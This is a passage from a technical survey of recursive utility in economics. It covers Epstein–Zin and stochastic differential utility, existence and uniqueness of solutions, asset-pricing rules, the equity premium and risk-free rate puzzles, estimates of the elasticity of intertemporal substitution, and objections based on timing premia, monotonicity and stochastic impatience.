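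The last two rows are the additive model, where γ = 1/ψ. Raising γ from 2 to 10 there reduces the value of sure growth, which involves no risk, and barely increases the share of consumption the person would give up for safety. With γ = 10, the risk is equivalent to losing 0.45 percentage points of growth whatever ψ is, but avoiding that loss is worth 17% of consumption when ψ = 1.5 and only 2.4% when ψ = 0.1. The shocks accumulate, so most of the risk falls on distant consumption. The person expects to be much richer by then, and with ψ = 0.1 places little value on extra consumption at that time. Obstfeld (1995), in *Evaluating Risky Consumption Paths*, argued more generally that the weights on lasting risks should depend on willingness to substitute over time as well as on risk aversion. More curvature in the additive model therefore changes the value of removing risk partly for reasons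 unrelated to risk aversion.

The formula describes a plan with no final date, and it is also the limit of finite plans that end with a bequest, as their final date moves later. Without a bequest, pairs with γ and ψ both above 1 are harder to justify, and *Consumption and Investment in Incomplete Markets with Epstein-Zin Preferences in Infinite Horizon* (2026) excludes them.

### Theories of risk that lead to the same choices

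By 1992 economists had several alternatives to expected utility, designed to explain experiments in which people break the independence axiom. Each gives a certainty equivalent that could serve as m. Duffie and Epstein found that with Brownian news, many of these alternatives lead to the same choices as expected utility. This is because m enters the equation for utility only through A, so two certainty equivalents with the same A are interchangeable.

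Consider two people with the same f. Ada follows expected utility with γ = 2, and Ben does not. Their certainty equivalents are

$$m_{Ada}=\frac{1}{E[1/V]},\qquad m_{Ben}=\left(\frac{E[V]}{E[1/V^2]}\right)^{1/3}$$

Ben's rule breaks the independence axiom, but both rules have A(v) = −2/v. Suppose each starts with a utility worth $50,000 a year and faces a gamble that would change it. The table shows how far the gamble lowers the certainty equivalent.

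| Gamble | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of gaining or losing $30,000 | $18,000 | $16,500 |
| Even chance of gaining or losing $500 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| One chance in 1,000 of losing $30,000 | $75 | $97 |

Ada and Ben disagree about the large toss but agree about the small one to within a tenth of a cent. Brownian news is a long series of very small tosses. If we halve the size of each toss and use four times as many, the total variance stays the same, but the disagreement over each toss shrinks by a factor of about sixteen. The total disagreement therefore falls to about a quarter of its previous size. In the limit, the disagreement disappears, and Ada and Ben choose the same plans.

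The result covers the smooth version of Mark Machina's generalisation of expected utility and the smooth members of a family developed by Soo Hong Chew and Eddie Dekel, in which a mixture of two gambles always ranks between them. Ben's rule belongs to this family. If prices and consumption moved only with Brownian news, economists could not use asset prices to distinguish these theories from expected utility. They could still distinguish recursive utility from the additive model, because a gap between γ and 1/ψ changes choices even when every risk is small.

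Jumps make it possible to identify more of m. In a Poisson process, a jump of known size may occur at any moment, with a very small chance in each short interval. Ada and Ben would pay different amounts to avoid a rare loss of $30,000. Duffie and Epstein showed that combining Poisson jumps with Brownian news is enough to identify m within Chew and Dekel's family, but not within Machina's wider class. Identifying m in that class requires larger gambles, such as a jump at a known date to one of many possible levels of consumption.

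Some later theories add ambiguity, where people do not know the odds. Skiadas (2013), in *Smooth Ambiguity Aversion toward Small Risks and Continuous-Time Recursive Utility*, found that a popular smooth model of ambiguity aversion also reduces to the Kreps–Porteus form, with Poisson jumps as well as Brownian news. A theory can therefore matter in a single experiment without changing the results of a continuous-time model of saving.

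The equivalence also requires the certainty equivalent m to be smooth. Halving a small gamble then cuts the premium to a quarter, because the premium depends on the variance. If m has a kink at certainty, halving the gamble only halves the premium. This property, called first-order risk aversion, can arise when m gives extra weight to disappointing results. As the time step Δ shrinks toward continuous time, the total premium grows without limit, because the premium for each step is proportional to √Δ and there are 1/Δ steps. Duffie and Epstein sketched a different kind of risk penalty for such cases, but described the sketch as purely formal.

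Skiadas's 2008 chapter avoids the difficulty by making the kink smaller as the steps get shorter. Utility's drift then contains a term proportional to σᵥ besides the usual one in σᵥ². The new term matters most for small risks, so someone with a kinked m may refuse even a small share in a favourable investment, which someone with a smooth m would always accept. Chen and Epstein (2002) extended stochastic differential utility to ambiguity by replacing a single set of odds with many possible sets. In one version of their model, the utility equation has the same form as Skiadas's, so a person who stays out of the stock market because of a kink in m can behave exactly like one who does not trust the odds.

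## Solving the equation and applying it to asset prices, 1992 to 2026

Theorem 1 leaves out most Epstein–Zin preferences because it requires a fixed limit on how fast f̄ changes with utility. For these preferences, the slope is

$$\frac{\partial\bar f}{\partial J}=\delta\left[(\theta-1)\left(\frac cV\right)^{\rho}-\theta\right],\qquad \theta=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-1/\psi}$$

where ρ is again 1 − 1/ψ and V is the steady consumption that is as good as the plan. In the additive model θ is 1, so the slope is always −δ. Otherwise it depends on c/V, which can be any positive number. For someone with γ = 2 and ψ = 1/4, the slope is −δ when consumption equals V, but about −667δ when consumption drops to a tenth of V. No constant k is large enough for every plan.

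When θ is at most 1, however, the slope never rises above −θδ. An upper limit on the slope is enough to ensure that two solutions with the same final value are equal at all earlier times, and later proofs use this.

### Plans with a final date

Duffie and Lions restricted the way consumption moves. They assumed that it depends on state variables, such as the condition of the economy, which follow a diffusion (a Brownian motion whose drift and volatility depend on the current state). Utility is then also a function of the state, and Itô's lemma turns the equation for V into a partial differential equation. In the example of growing consumption, where consumption is the only state variable, the equation is

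$$\mu cV'(c)+\tfrac12\sigma^2c^2V''(c)+f(c,V)+\tfrac12A(V)\,\sigma^2c^2V'(c)^2=0$$

and the earlier solution, V = kc, satisfies it. For plans with a final date, Duffie and Lions proved that there is exactly one solution if consumption and the bequest do not grow too fast with the state variables. They solved the problem with both amounts capped, and showed that the solutions stay within bounds as the caps rise.

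They also warned that one range of parameters, corresponding to a negative θ, was "a rather delicate special case". Dang (2021) points out in *Infinite Horizon Stochastic Differential Utility of Epstein-Zin Type* that when γ and ψ are both above 1, their uniqueness result requires consumption to stay between fixed positive bounds. Consumption that grows steadily eventually exceeds any fixed upper bound. Duffie and Epstein had already used these preferences to price assets, assuming that a solution existed.

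In 1999 Mark Schroder and Costis Skiadas proved existence and uniqueness for finite plans without a bequest, and did not need state variables. Thomas Seiferling and Frank Seifried later added bequests and bounded the value of a plan. Someone with Epstein–Zin preferences values a plan no more than someone with additive preferences whose risk aversion is the smaller of γ and 1/ψ, and no less than someone with additive preferences whose risk aversion is the larger. In the growth example with μ = 2%, σ = 3% and δ = 3%, someone with γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5 values the plan at 1.76 times present consumption. The upper bound is 2.10, from additive preferences with γ = 2/3, and the lower bound is 1.21, from additive preferences with γ = 10.

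*Stochastic Differential Utility* also gave only a heuristic derivation of the equation from discrete time, as *Optimal Consumption for Recursive Preferences with Local Substitution* (2022) notes. The derivation drops terms that are tiny in each step, but the number of steps grows as they get shorter, so a proof had to show that the total of the dropped terms goes to zero. According to Bayraktar and Lawless in *Infinite Horizon Optimal Consumption* (2026), Holger Kraft and Seifried did this in 2014. In the growth example, the Epstein–Zin formula gives 1.749 with yearly steps and 1.762 with monthly steps, compared with 1.763 in continuous time.

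### Plans that never end

Models of asset prices usually have no final date, so there is no final value from which to work backwards. Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome (2022), in *The infinite-horizon investment–consumption problem for Epstein–Zin stochastic differential utility. I*, argue that many of the parameters in use then make no economic sense. They multiply J by e^(−δθt), which removes the second term of f̄ and leaves

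$$\hat J_t=E_t\left[\int_t^\infty\delta e^{-\delta s}\,\frac{c_s^{\,\rho}}{\rho}\,\big((1-\gamma)\hat J_s\big)^{1-1/\theta}\,ds\right]$$

The left side has the same sign as 1 − γ, and the right side has the same sign as ρ. With γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5, the left side is negative and the right side is an integral of positive numbers, so they can't be equal. A solution therefore requires θ to be positive, which means γ and 1/ψ must both be above 1 or both below it.

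| γ | ψ | θ | Solutions of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | One |
| 10 | 1/2 | 9 | Several, including zero |
| 1/2 (Clara) | 1/2 | −1/2 | None |
| 10 | 3/2 | −27 | None |

If θ is above 1, zero is always a solution, because future utility multiplies the contribution of present consumption. Herdegen and his co-authors later addressed this by selecting what they call a proper solution, which is never zero while the remaining consumption has value. Their analysis does not cover Ruth and Omar, whose γ is 1.

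A negative θ can work when the plan has a final date and a bequest, because the value of the bequest can outweigh the contribution of consumption. The later the final date, the larger the contribution the bequest has to outweigh. For someone with γ = 10, ψ = 1.5 and δ = 3% who will certainly consume one unit a year forever, utility today is −1/9 on the rescaled index. The first ten years of consumption contribute about +366, and everything afterwards contributes about −366. Herdegen and colleagues call this a utility bubble, because the value comes from a distant future that never arrives, and they say it casts doubt on the whole literature that uses such parameters.

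I­t is a serious objection, but it seems to apply to the index more than to the preferences. This person's V is exactly 1, as it should be. For any sure path, the usual solution is

$$V_0^{\,\rho}=\int_0^\infty\delta e^{-\delta s}c_s^{\,\rho}\,ds$$

which is ordinary discounted utility and contains no bubble. Yuki Shigeta has recently shown, as *Consumption and Investment in Incomplete Markets with Epstein-Zin Preferences in Infinite Horizon* reports, that another scale with the same ranking of plans removes the bubble, and has constructed utility for negative θ as a limit of finite plans.

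Dang had reached a similar view in 2021. The usual way to single out a solution is to require that utility in the distant future, multiplied by a suitable exponential, shrinks to zero. With θ = −27 the multiplier is e^(27δT), and the product does not shrink to zero even for a steady plan. The only solution that meets the requirement gives every plan a utility of zero. Dang instead requires utility to lie between the two additive values, and applies this to an economy with long-lasting changes in growth. A negative θ therefore looks usable, but anyone who uses it has to say which solution they mean and why.

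Utility must also be finite. In the growth example, this requires δ to be greater than ρ(μ − γσ²/2), where μ − γσ²/2 is the certain growth rate that gives the same utility as the risky one. In discrete time, *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) likewise expresses the conditions for Epstein–Zin preferences as limits on this kind of growth rate.

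### Investing when prospects change

If the safe rate and the average return and volatility of a risky fund never change, the best share of wealth to put in the fund is its expected excess return divided by γ times its variance, and ψ affects only spending. With an expected excess return of 4% and a volatility of 16%, someone with γ = 4 puts 39% of their wealth in the fund.

In reality, returns and volatility vary, and investors often cannot insure against the changes because the market is incomplete, meaning that some risks have no matching asset. The variation adds a term to the best share in the fund, because an asset that does well when prospects worsen is worth holding as a hedge. This term depends on ψ as well as γ, since it reflects how much the person will want to spend in each situation.

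*Consumption Investment Optimization with Epstein-Zin Utility in Incomplete Markets* (Xing, 2015) solved the problem for plans with a finite horizon when γ and ψ are both above 1. The two 2026 papers extend the theory to plans with an infinite horizon. Bayraktar and Lawless cover θ between 0 and 1. They find the best plan by minimising a single quantity over all candidate solutions, so they don't have to guess how the solution behaves in extreme market conditions. The method also allows expected returns to take extreme values more often than a normal distribution would predict.

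*Consumption and Investment in Incomplete Markets with Epstein-Zin Preferences in Infinite Horizon* also covers θ above 1 by solving the equation over a limited range of market conditions and then widening the range. When γ is also above 1, its proof that the plan is best covers only a restricted class of plans. Both papers assume that the share of wealth a person would spend if current conditions lasted forever never gets close to zero. Neither covers negative θ, so neither applies when γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5.

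All these methods work backwards, so an investor has to settle on preferences, a horizon and a model of the market at the start. In *Forward recursive aggregator systems and the forward Epstein–Zin recursive paradigm* (2026), Bensaid, Matoussi and Zariphopoulou build recursive utility forward in time, so the investor can revise all three as news arrives.

### The two-factor pricing rule

To explain prices, economists often treat the whole economy as a single investor who must be willing to hold all existing assets. An asset that pays well when this investor is already well off is poor insurance, so it must offer a higher average return. In the additive model, consumption alone measures how well off the investor is, and an asset's average return exceeds the safe rate by γ times the covariance of its return with consumption growth. Douglas Breeden derived this rule in 1979. An older rule, the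 capital asset pricing model, uses covariance with the return on the whole market instead.

Duffie and Epstein showed in their companion article that recursive utility combines the two. With Epstein–Zin preferences, the value of a little more consumption now is

$$\frac{\partial\bar f}{\partial c}=\delta\,c^{-1/\psi}\,V^{1/\psi-\gamma}$$

In the additive model, γ equals 1/ψ and V drops out. When γ differs from 1/ψ, bad news about the future affects the value of a dollar today even if consumption does not change.

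Nobody can observe V, but the investor's choices reveal it. Suppose that all income comes from investments, so V is proportional to wealth W in any given state of the market. One more dollar of wealth is then worth V^(1−γ)/W. Under the best plan, a dollar spent and a dollar saved are worth the same. Setting the two values equal gives

$$V^{\rho}=\delta\,W\,c^{-1/\psi}$$

If wealth rises while consumption stays the same, then, the future must have changed. Substituting for V shows that the value of a dollar is proportional to

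$$c^{-\theta/\psi}\,W^{\theta-1}$$

Assets that pay off when this quantity is low must compensate the investor. An asset's expected excess return is therefore

$$\frac{\theta}{\psi}\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\text{return},\frac{dc}{c}\right)+(1-\theta)\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\text{return},\frac{dW}{W}\right)$$

with both covariances measured per year.

In the additive model θ is 1, and only consumption matters. If everyone were like Omar, θ would be 0 and only the market would matter. With γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5, the weights are −18 on consumption and 28 on the market. The weight on consumption is negative, even though the investor is averse to consumption risk, because for a given rise in the market, a smaller rise in consumption means that more of the good news is about the future, and this investor cares a great deal about such news.

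In discrete time, economists had derived this rule only as an approximation, by assuming that consumption and returns are jointly lognormal. The continuous-time version is exact, but it requires everyone to have the same preferences and information, while Breeden's rule allows people to differ. The continuous-time version also requires the return on all wealth, including skills and other things that nobody trades. Duffie and Epstein therefore derived an alternative for an economy with several goods, which uses a relative price such as the real wage as a proxy for the unobserved future.

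### The safe rate and the equity premium

In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott compared the additive model with American data from 1889 to 1978. After inflation, shares had returned about 7% a year and safe short-term debt less than 1%. The model could explain this gap of about 6 percentage points, called the equity premium, only with an implausibly large γ, because consumption had varied so little. A large γ also causes another problem, which can be seen in an economy with steady growth.

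Let consumption grow at an average of μ with volatility σ, as in the earlier example. Duffie and Epstein showed that the safe rate equals the average rate at which the discounted value of a dollar of wealth declines. Working this out for Epstein–Zin preferences gives

$$r=\delta+\frac{\mu}{\psi}-\frac{\gamma}{2}\left(1+\frac1\psi\right)\sigma^2$$

People want to borrow if they are impatient, or if they expect to be richer later and dislike uneven consumption, so the interest rate has to be high enough to discourage them. The last term reflects saving against risk, which lowers the rate.

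Suppose δ = 1%, μ = 2%, σ = 2% and γ = 10. In the additive model ψ must be 0.1, so growth alone adds 20 percentage points and the safe rate is 18.8%. With ψ = 1.5, growth adds only 1.3 points and the safe rate is 2.0%. In 1989 Philippe Weil called the additive model's overly high safe rate the risk-free rate puzzle, and separating γ from ψ largely solves it.

The separation does nothing for the equity premium. Consider an asset that pays out the economy's total consumption. With steady growth, its price is a fixed multiple of consumption, so both covariances in the pricing rule equal σ². The weights always add up to γ:

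$$\frac\theta\psi+1-\theta=\gamma$$

The premium is γσ², or 0.4%, for any value of ψ. A premium of 6% on this asset would need γ = 150. In the model, the asset's price is also no more volatile than consumption, which has a volatility of 2% a year. Actual share prices are several times more volatile.

Narayana Kocherlakota proved a stronger result in 1990. If consumption growth is independent from year to year and has the same distribution each year, an additive model with the same γ and a different discount rate gives exactly the same asset prices as the Epstein–Zin model. In the example, an additive investor with γ = 10 and δ = −15.8% also produces a safe rate of 2.0% and a premium of 0.4%. The prices match because V moves in proportion to consumption, so the value of a dollar depends on consumption only through c^(−γ). The parameter ψ then affects only the average rate at which that value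 declines, and changing the discount rate can have the same effect.

Kocherlakota's result means that prices alone cannot reveal ψ in such an economy. The additive explanation is still less believable, because its investor would have to value a unit of utility next year about 17% more than a unit now, and few people are that patient. Separation therefore helps only if we know something about impatience from a source other than prices.

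### Risks to long-run growth

Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron avoided this result in 2004 by dropping the assumption of independent growth. In their model, average growth and the volatility of consumption both rise and fall slowly. News about growth barely changes consumption this year, but its effects add up over many years, so V moves far more than c. When γ is above 1/ψ, bad news about the future raises the value of a dollar now, so investors require a premium to hold assets that fall on such news, whereas this risk carries no premium in the additive model.

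Suppose that growth still averages 2%, but news changes it with a standard deviation of one percentage point a year, independently of the ordinary shocks to consumption. Each change fades at 20% a year, so half of it has gone after about three and a half years. For an investor with γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5, a rise of one point in growth raises V by about 4.8%. If we write s for the yearly volatility that growth news gives to ln V, the premium on the consumption asset is approximately

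$$\gamma\sigma^2+\left(\gamma-\frac1\psi\right)\left(1-\frac1\psi\right)s^2$$

The table compares this economy with the one that has steady growth, keeping γ = 10.

| ψ | Safe rate, steady growth | Premium, steady growth | Safe rate, changing growth | Premium, changing growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (additive) | 18.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 4.4% | 0.4% | 5.2% | −1.3% |
| 1.5 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

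The sign of the extra premium depends on whether ψ is above 1. Good news about growth raises expected payments, but it also raises interest rates, which lowers the present value of those payments. When ψ is below 1, the effect of interest rates is larger and the asset's price falls on good news. The asset is then a hedge, and investors accept a lower return on it. Long-run risk models therefore need ψ above 1 as well as a large γ, and this combination makes θ negative.

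A premium of 1.1% is still too small, but dividends respond more strongly to the economy than consumption does. If they respond three times as strongly to growth news, as Bansal and Yaron assumed, the premium on shares in this example is a little over 4%. With γ = 10, ψ = 1.5 and changing volatility, Bansal and Yaron's model gave a premium of 6.8% and a safe rate of 0.9%. The American figures from 1929 to 1998 were 6.3% and 0.9%.

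The model relies heavily on slow changes in growth, which are hard to detect in consumption data. Jason Beeler and John Campbell objected in 2012 that, if the model were right, share prices would predict consumption growth much better than they do. In the model, separating γ from ψ can help explain the equity premium when combined with this kind of risk, but the evidence for the risk comes largely from the prices it is meant to explain.

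### Estimates of ψ

The formula for the safe rate suggests a way to measure ψ. Solving it for growth gives

$$\mu=\psi r+\text{constant}$$

if risk does not change. So if real interest rates are one percentage point higher, people should plan for consumption growth that is ψ points higher. Researchers regress consumption growth on the real interest rate, using earlier data to predict the rate so that surprises do not distort the result. In 1988 Robert Hall argued that this regression measures ψ, not the inverse of risk aversion, and his estimates for the United States were close to zero.

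Bansal and Yaron replied that risk does change. When volatility rises, people save more and the interest rate falls, even if expected growth stays the same. The "constant" then moves with the interest rate, which can push the estimate of ψ well below its true value. Real interest rates are also hard to predict, which makes the estimates imprecise.

Estimates of ψ are somewhat higher when researchers use household data to look at asset owners separately, because people who own few assets have little reason to respond to returns. Annette Vissing-Jørgensen found in 2002 that ψ was about 0.3 to 0.4 for shareholders and 0.8 to 1 for bondholders. Other researchers use differences in interest rates that are unrelated to the state of the economy. Jonathan Gruber obtained about 2 from differences in taxes on interest income, while Michael Best and colleagues (2020) obtained about 0.1 from jumps in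 British mortgage rates at certain loan sizes.

Tomáš Havránek reviewed 2,735 published estimates of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, in 2015. He found that researchers tend to leave out negative or insignificant results, which biases the average upwards. After correcting for this, he put the average for people who own assets at about 0.3 to 0.4. That is far below the 1.5 used in many finance models, but *Equilibrium prices under hidden Markov fundamentals* (2026) still describes γ and ψ both above 1 as the empirically common case.

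The difference matters for both puzzles. With γ = 10 and ψ = 0.35, the safe rate in the steady-growth example is 5.9%, which is much closer to the historical rate than 18.8% but still far above it. At these values, long-run growth risk also lowers the premium on the consumption asset. But θ is about 4.8, so the parameters that household data support satisfy Herdegen and his co-authors' condition, while those that best fit asset prices violate it.

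## Whether the separation is complete

In the Epstein–Zin formula, γ and ψ also determine when a person wants to hear news and how much they mind bad years being clustered together. Even if economists agreed on the values of γ and ψ, they would still have to accept the additional attitudes those values imply. Most of the theoretical objections since 1989 concern these attitudes.

### Three attitudes and two parameters

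The entanglement that Epstein and Zin warned about makes a change in γ hard to interpret. Clara's ψ is 1/2, so under the formula she prefers late news if her γ is below 2 and early news if it is above 2. Suppose a bad experience makes her more cautious about bets, and her γ rises from 1/2 to 3. The formula now implies that she wants early news, even if her feelings about waiting haven't changed. If her saving also changes, an economist can't tell whether the cause is her caution or her new preference for early news.

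The best defence is that the preference about timing is a side effect worth tolerating. Epstein and colleagues point out that allowing this preference lets a model with consistent plans separate γ from ψ, at least partly. This defence is much more persuasive if the side effect is small.

### The price of early news

To find out how large it is, Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki asked what share of consumption a person would give up, now and in every later month, to have all risk resolved next month. They called the largest acceptable share the timing premium. The news concerns consumption rather than income, so the person cannot use it to plan better. If U is the utility of the original stream and U* the utility of the same stream with early news, both measured as steady consumption, the premium is

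$$\pi^*=1-\frac{U}{U^*}$$

They applied this to Bansal and Yaron's model, in which average growth changes slowly. For ψ = 1 and constant volatility, there is an exact formula:

$$\pi^*=1-\exp\left[-\frac{\gamma-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\beta^2\sigma^2}{1-\beta^2}\left(1+\frac{\kappa^2\beta^2}{(1-\beta a)^2}\right)\right]$$

Here σ is the monthly volatility of consumption, κ is the size of growth news relative to σ, and a is the share of a change in growth that remains the next month. Bansal and Yaron's values are σ = 0.78%, κ = 0.044, a = 0.979 and β = 0.998. With γ = 10, the premium is 27%, but it would be under 7% without growth news (κ = 0).

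The premium is large because distant risks lower utility more when news about them arrives gradually. In that case the person takes a new certainty equivalent each month, and the variance of a shock t months away has a weight proportional to βᵗ. When all the news comes at once, the person judges a single discounted total, and the weight is only β²ᵗ. With ψ = 1, early news therefore removes almost exactly half of the loss in log utility from risk.

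| Consumption in the model | ψ | Timing premium, γ = 7.5 | Timing premium, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing growth, constant volatility | 1 | 20% | 27% |
| Changing growth, constant volatility | 1.5 | 23% | 29% |
| Changing growth and volatility | 1.5 | 24% | 31% |

In the last case, a person who expects to consume about $50,000 a year would give up about $15,500 a year for life to get information they cannot act on. The premium falls to between 7% and 10% if growth is independent from month to month. In models of rare economic disasters, it is about 20% if disasters are independent and about 40% if the risk of disaster is persistent.

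One possible justification for such a premium is Kreps and Porteus's suggestion that early news might help with planning that the model leaves out, but Epstein and colleagues want a more concrete story before they believe that this is worth a quarter of lifetime consumption. People might also give up consumption to avoid anxiety. But someone who dislikes waiting for news will feel differently about the same risk as the date of the news approaches, and may want to change plans. Recursive utility rules out such changes, so anxiety cannot justify the premium in this model.

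The three economists relied on introspection to argue against these figures because they knew of no market or experimental evidence on the size of the premium at the time. They argue that economists already judge γ by introspection. Mehra and Prescott treated values above 10 as implausible, and most later work has stayed within that limit.

The problem seems to lie more with the calibration than with the model. With γ = 2, ψ = 1 and the same growth news, the formula gives a timing premium of only 3.5%, which is easy to accept. But the calibrated model needs a large γ and persistent growth to explain the equity premium, and both also make the timing premium large. The formula has no third parameter that could reduce one premium without changing the other.

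### What "more risk averse" means

The usual comparison of risk aversion, which Duffie and Epstein also used, covers only choices between a gamble and a sure plan. People rarely have a completely sure plan available, so Bommier and colleagues proposed a stricter definition that also covers choices between two gambles. Under this definition, one person is more risk averse than another if the second accepts every increase in risk that the first accepts.

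This definition requires a way to tell which gamble is riskier. One coin toss counts as riskier than another if its better result is better than both of the other's results and its worse result is worse than both. Such a spread clearly increases risk. "Better" and "worse" refer to the ranking of sure lifetime plans, which the two people must share.

Kihlstrom and Mirman's repaired model passes this test, because a more concave φ always makes a person more risk averse in the new sense. A family based on John Quiggin's theory, in which people give extra weight to bad outcomes, also passes. Epstein–Zin preferences fail, because if two people have the same ψ but any two different values of γ, neither is more risk averse than the other in this sense.

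To see how this can happen, let Lina be like Omar, adding up the dollars of two years, except that her γ is 2. They can choose between these plans:

| | This year | Next year, with equal chances | Two-year total | Value to Omar (γ = 1) | Value to Lina (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide plan | $20,000 | $100,000 or $60,000 | $120,000 or $80,000 | $97,500 | $95,000 |
| Narrow plan | $78,000 | $40,000 or $10,000 | $118,000 or $88,000 | $98,000 | $94,000 |

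Omar and Lina both care only about total consumption when there is no risk, and the total can turn out both higher and lower under the wide plan than under the narrow one. Yet Lina, who has the higher γ, chooses the wide plan, while Omar chooses the narrow one. This happens because γ measures aversion to proportional risk in next year's consumption, and that risk is larger in the narrow plan, where next year's consumption is low.

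Omar's preferences also violate monotonicity, the rule that a gamble is better if it gives a better result however the coin lands. Suppose one plan gives him $60,000 this year and then $40,000 or $10,000, depending on a coin toss, for a total of $100,000 or $70,000. A second plan gives him $10,000 and then $88,000 or $58,000, so its total is $2,000 lower either way. He values the first at $80,000 and the second at about $81,400. He therefore prefers the second plan, even though he considers it worse whether the coin lands heads or tails. According to Dillenberger and colleagues, Antoine Bommier, Asen Kochov and François Le Grand showed in 2017 that many models that separate γ from ψ have this defect, including common versions of Epstein–Zin preferences.

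One family of recursive preferences never has the defect. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed it in 1995, in the form

$$V_t=u(c_t)-\frac{\beta}{k}\ln E_t\left[e^{-kV_{t+1}}\right]$$

where a higher k means more aversion to risk. When u is the logarithm, these are Epstein–Zin preferences with ψ = 1. Monotonicity is therefore compatible with recursive utility and some separation, but not with free choice of both parameters.

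The stricter definition matters most for saving. Precautionary saving is the extra amount people save because they cannot insure next year's income. It rises with risk aversion in Kihlstrom and Mirman's model, at least for small risks, but can rise and then fall with γ under Epstein–Zin preferences. Suppose next year's income will be $20,000 or $80,000, with equal probability. Saving one more dollar raises the certainty equivalent of next year's consumption by $1.25 if γ = 1, by $1.36 if γ = 2 and by only $1.08 if γ = 10. Saving makes the risk smaller relative to consumption, which raises the certainty equivalent most at moderate values of γ. At very high values, the certainty equivalent depends almost entirely on the worse outcome, which rises by only a dollar.

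Bommier and his co-authors prove that, under weak conditions, greater risk aversion in their sense always raises precautionary saving. A more risk-averse person is more willing to accept less in good outcomes to have more in bad ones. If the return on saving is risky instead, the direction of the effect again depends on whether ψ is above 1.

A defender of γ can reply that the comparison between Omar and Lina goes wrong only because the two plans differ in this year's sure consumption. If this year's consumption is the same in both plans, a higher γ never makes a person more willing to accept a spread. That is enough for choosing a portfolio after deciding how much to save. But the saving decision itself changes present consumption, so economists should be careful about calling every effect of γ on saving an effect of risk aversion.

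### Stochastic impatience

Dillenberger and colleagues ask which of two coin tosses a person would prefer. Both raise consumption permanently. In the first, heads raises it by 20% starting today, and tails by 10% starting next year. In the second, heads raises it by 10% starting today, and tails by 20% starting next year. Someone who wants the larger gain paired with the earlier date chooses the first. The researchers call this preference stochastic impatience, and it also has to hold for other amounts and dates, including cuts in consumption.

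In the additive model, it is the same as ordinary impatience. The first toss has the higher expected discounted utility, because the delay applies to the smaller gain. But its results are also more spread out, since they are the best of the four (20% today) and the worst (10% next year). As γ rises with ψ fixed, the spread matters more, and eventually the person switches to the second toss.

For example, if β is 0.97 a year and ψ is 1.5, a 20% rise that starts next year is as good as a 19.4% rise that starts today, and a delayed 10% rise is as good as an immediate 9.7%. The last two columns of the table show the sure, immediate and permanent rise that is as good as each toss.

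| | Heads | Tails | γ = 2/3 (additive) | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First toss | 20% from today | 10% from next year | 14.8% | 13.72% |
| Second toss | 10% from today | 20% from next year | 14.6% | 13.75% |

Dillenberger and his co-authors summarise their general result as requiring γ and 1/ψ to be sufficiently close. In a wide class of models, a function φ is applied to discounted lifetime utility before the expectation is taken, and stochastic impatience limits how far φ can curve in either direction. The exact condition for Epstein–Zin preferences is less symmetric. It requires 1/ψ to be no greater than γ when γ is below 1, and at least γ when γ is above 1, in which case 1/ψ can be much larger than γ.

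The condition 0 < θ ≤ 1, where θ is again (1 − γ)/(1 − 1/ψ), covers both cases. In that range, the infinite-horizon utility equation also has exactly one solution. With γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5, θ is −27, so the parameters that help explain asset prices fall outside this range.

Every application that Dillenberger and colleagues know of has γ above both 1 and 1/ψ, so it violates the property for some gains. They find that people with the parameters of four well-known papers, with γ between 9 and 10 and ψ between 1.1 and 2.18, would choose the second toss. A person with ψ below 1 may also choose it. With γ = 10 and β = 0.998, this happens for any ψ above about 0.26. Lower risk aversion helps but does not rule out violations. With γ = 4 and ψ = 2, as in a model of rare disasters, a violation appears when the two possible gains are 35% and 40%.

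Choosing the second toss seems less damaging than violating monotonicity, because the person gets a narrower range of results in return. In the example, the two tosses are almost equally good. A cautious person could also reject the principle in general, since it forbids them to trade much of the average for safety. The question is still a useful test, because someone who chooses the second toss must have a substantial gap between γ and 1/ψ, and the experimenter can detect it without estimating either parameter.

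A person with γ above 1 who accepts stochastic impatience must either prefer late news and like good years to come together, or be indifferent about both. Stochastic impatience is compatible with strict correlation aversion only if γ lies between 1/ψ and 1, as it does for the person with γ = 0.75 and ψ = 2 who valued the coin programmes.

Economists who want to keep stochastic impatience could explain people's reluctance to invest by distrust of the odds, mistaken beliefs about shares or inertia, rather than by a large γ. These all reduce investment without affecting choices between coin tosses with known odds. Replacing expected utility with a rule that gives extra weight to disappointing results does not help, because in continuous time such rules violate stochastic impatience whenever they imply first-order risk aversion. Selden and Stux's formula satisfies the principle and still separates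 γ from ψ, but plans made under it are not consistent over time.

### Hedging or information

When one coin toss settles many years at once, good years cannot offset bad ones, but the person learns the whole future early. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, studied whether that drawback outweighs the attraction of knowing early. In terms of the coin programmes, he compared A, where one toss sets consumption in both periods, with C, where each period has its own toss and the person learns each result only when it comes.

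Stanca uses "correlation aversion" for a preference for C over A. This differs from the older definition, which compares A with B and so keeps the timing of the news the same. He considers recursive preferences of the form

$$V_t=u(c_t)+\beta\,\varphi^{-1}\big(E_t[\varphi(V_{t+1})]\big)$$

where φ describes aversion to risk in future utility. Suppose that φ is such that people prefer early news whatever their β. Stanca proves that they are then always averse to correlation in his sense exactly when φ is concave and relative risk aversion in utility never falls as utility rises. Epstein–Zin preferences with γ above 1/ψ meet this condition, because their relative risk aversion in utility is constant. For them, hedging always matters more than information.

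The reason lies in how fast absolute risk aversion falls. Write A(x) for −φ″(x)/φ′(x), where x is future utility, and let y be utility from the present period. Stanca measures the strength of the preference for early news by

$$A(x)-\beta A(\beta x+y)$$

The first term is the person's aversion to a future risk judged alone, and the second is their aversion to the same risk judged as part of a total that includes the present. If A falls quickly as utility rises, the difference is large and early news is valuable. Stanca's condition limits how quickly A can fall, so that the value of the news does not exceed the value of hedging.

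With Epstein–Zin preferences, the measure becomes

$$(1-\theta)\,\frac{y}{x(\beta x+y)}$$

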